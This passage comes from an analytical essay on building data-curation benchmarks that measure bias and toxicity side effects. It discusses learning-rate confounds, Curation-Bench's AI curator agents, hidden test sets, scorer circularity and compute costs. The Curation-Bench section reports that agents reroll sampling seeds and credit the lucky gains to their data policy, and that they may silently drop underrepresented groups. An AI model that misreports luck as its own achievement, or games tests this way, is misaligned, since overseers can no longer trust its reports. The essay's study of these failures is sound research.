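The paper explains this with an approximation for a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the training data and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the validation data, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{T}H\,\nabla\ell$$

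The first term depends on how well the training data moves the model in a direction that improves it on the validation data. The second depends on $H$, the curvature of the validation loss, and grows with the square of the learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can reverse the ranking of two datasets. This happened with DataComp-LM's baseline dataset, which beat a more strictly deduplicated version at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one.

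Any curation benchmark has to fix the training recipe to make a controlled comparison, but a dataset can then score higher partly because the fixed learning rate suits it.

The main results cover prediction error and five capability tests, and no study seems to have shown the same reliability for side effects. The nearest evidence comes from *IF-GUIDE*, which uses one model to find the training tokens that promote toxic output and then retrains another model to suppress them. The choice of the first model changed the second model's toxicity by at most about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model with 160 million parameters often did about as well as one with a billion. This shows that small models can locate toxic text, but it doesn't show that they can rank datasets by how toxic a larger model trained on each would be.

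Some side effects are more likely than others to transfer from small models to large ones. Prediction error on a dialect is a good candidate because it is the same kind of quantity as the prediction errors in the 23-recipe study, where low learning rates improved the rankings on nearly every type of text. Toxic generation is harder to predict because a small model trained at a tiny learning rate may barely write coherent sentences, and misaligned behaviour after post-training is harder still. These are inferences, but *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) makes the general point that a small model cannot reveal a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. It adds that small experiments alone cannot show whether their results carry over, so researchers have to check at the larger scale.

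König and colleagues also warn against fine-tuning an existing model on each dataset instead of training from scratch. Privacy researchers often take this shortcut, but it tends to exaggerate how much a model leaks because fine-tuning repeats the same examples many times. It could exaggerate side effects in a curation benchmark in the same way. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict bias and safety problems before any training, but it also concerns fine-tuning data.

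A direct test would take fairly little compute because the DataDecide suite already contains models trained on the same 25 recipes. Researchers could run the stereotype tests on its smaller models and check whether the recipes rank in the same order as they do at a billion parameters. They would need several seeds per recipe to interpret the result, because the seed may account for about half the variance in CrowS-Pairs scores between recipes. With that much noise at both sizes, the expected correlation between single runs would be only about 0.5 even if the true rankings were identical. With five runs per recipe, it would be about 0.85.

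### AI agents as curators

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* introduced Curation-Bench in June 2026. The benchmark has AI agents curate data to improve evaluation scores. An agent inspects the pool, writes a script that selects examples, and submits the result. After training, the software returns the overall score and the score on each test, and the agent revises its script, usually for ten rounds.

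In the main task, the agent chooses 10,000 of about 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. The score is an average over eight tests of skills such as reading text in pictures and solving visual mathematics problems. None of the eight tests measures social bias, toxicity or misuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published selection methods. It had a larger relative lead on DataComp's smallest filtering task, where it scored 0.166 against 0.147 for the best of DataComp's own filters.

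These scores are the best of each session, so luck raises them. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best scored 32.5. That 0.6-point gain from luck is larger than Claude Code's lead over the published methods. In one session, the agent changed only the seed of its random sampling, and the score fell from 33.1 to 32.3. The paper lists as a common failure that agents spend rounds trying different seeds and credit the gain to their data policy. Retraining the final choice several times with new seeds would give a fairer score.

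The paper warns that agents may amplify biases or silently remove underrepresented groups, and advises treating their datasets as candidates that people or software should review for representation, safety and licences. This is sensible advice, but the benchmark's score doesn't depend on it, so an agent isn't rewarded for following it. The risk probably grows as the search gets longer, because each round is another chance to discard something the tests don't cover. Average scores were still rising after 50 rounds.

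Much of the review could be automatic. Curation-Bench records which examples each agent kept, so an auditor could calculate pass rates by group without training a model. If the software returned those rates with the capability score, or rejected datasets that broke a limit, the agent would have to search within the limits. But then it would also be optimising against the side-effect tests.

### Tests as targets

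Once a safety test affects the ranking, entrants will select data that improves their results on that test, and they can do so without cheating. For example, an agent that sees a stereotype score after every round could discover that removing most sentences about religion improves the score.

Hidden tests are the usual safeguard against overfitting to a benchmark, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* also suggests them. Entrants would develop their filters with public questions, and the organisers would score the final dataset once on private ones. The private questions should differ in format as well as wording, for example by asking for a free response where the public version offers two options. Otherwise, a dataset that teaches the model to recognise the format could score well on both sets. Testing opposed outcomes together also helps. For example, removing sentences about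 religion to improve one score should lower another by making the model worse at recognising religious hate speech.

The organisers also need a strict check for copied test items. Curation-Bench blocks a submission only if the rate of exact matches with a test reaches 10 percent or the rate of near-copies reaches 20 percent. Lower rates trigger at most a warning. These thresholds seem too lenient for a safety test with a few hundred questions.

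A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't read. Critics found many faulty items in StereoSet only because it was public. Organisers could publish each private set after one round of the contest and write a new one for the next, but good questions are expensive to write, and changing the set makes scores harder to compare over time.

### One classifier for filtering and scoring

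The benchmark should also avoid the circularity in the study by Longpre and colleagues, where one classifier both filtered the data and scored the output. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conditions for this have become common. Of the papers it surveyed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. In an early evaluation by its makers, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

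Perspective's unannounced updates have had large effects on toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark also changed. Old results will soon be even harder to reproduce, because according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs only until December 31, 2026.

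A new benchmark therefore needs a different scorer, which should be a model whose weights the organisers can store, so that the same version scores every entry. Entrants should declare which classifiers they used as filters. Two scorers would be better than one, with human readers checking a sample of the cases where the scorers disagree.

Toxicity scorers may be less independent than they seem, because Jigsaw supplied many of the labelled comments used to build other classifiers. Two classifiers with different names may therefore have learned the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that agreement with labels from the same annotation scheme does not show that the scheme measures toxicity well. At least one scorer should be built on labels from different annotators who used a different definition of toxicity.

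### Disagreement about what to remove

People disagree about which text is harmful, including people within the group that a filter is meant to protect. The native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues rarely agreed about which texts reinforced stereotypes. Toxicity also depends on who is speaking to whom, because a word that is an insult from a stranger can be a joke between friends, but Perspective scored each text in isolation.

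A benchmark cannot resolve this, but it can make the choices visible. It can report scores separately for each group of annotators instead of taking a majority vote, and publish pass rates without declaring that they should be equal across groups. Setting limits is harder because somebody has to choose the numbers. The organisers could ask panels from the affected groups to propose limits, then publish the reasons for them and the rankings that other plausible limits would produce. If the same dataset ranks first under all of them, the disagreement matters little for the ranking. If not, readers can at least see which limits change the result.

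None of this helps people whom the group labels leave out, such as speakers of a dialect for which no transcripts exist.

### Cost

Repeated runs would use most of the compute. If 25 datasets each needed 23 runs, the benchmark would require training 575 models. At about 4 GPU-hours per run, DataComp's smallest scale would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, which a university group could afford, but its largest scale would take 23 million. Evaluation also adds to the total. In Curation-Bench's version of the smallest task, it takes about two hours, as long as training.

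Organisers can reduce the number of training runs each entrant needs by sharing the reference models. If they train 100 models on the unfiltered pool and use them for every comparison with it, an entrant needs 13 runs instead of 23 to detect a one-point difference from the pool. Detecting the same difference between two entrants would still take 23 runs each.

The benchmark can also run in stages. Every entry could start with a full audit of its pass rates, which takes little compute. Each dataset would then get one or two small runs, enough to reveal large side effects, and only the few with the best capability scores would get the full set of runs and the tests after post-training. The final comparison should use new seeds, because some finalists will have scored well in the first round by luck. One or two larger runs for the finalists would start to show whether their side effects persist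 at scale.

With staging, the first round selects mainly on capability, so a dataset that produces slightly less capable but much safer models may never reach the final. Reserving some places for datasets that do well in the audit would reduce that risk but require a few more runs.
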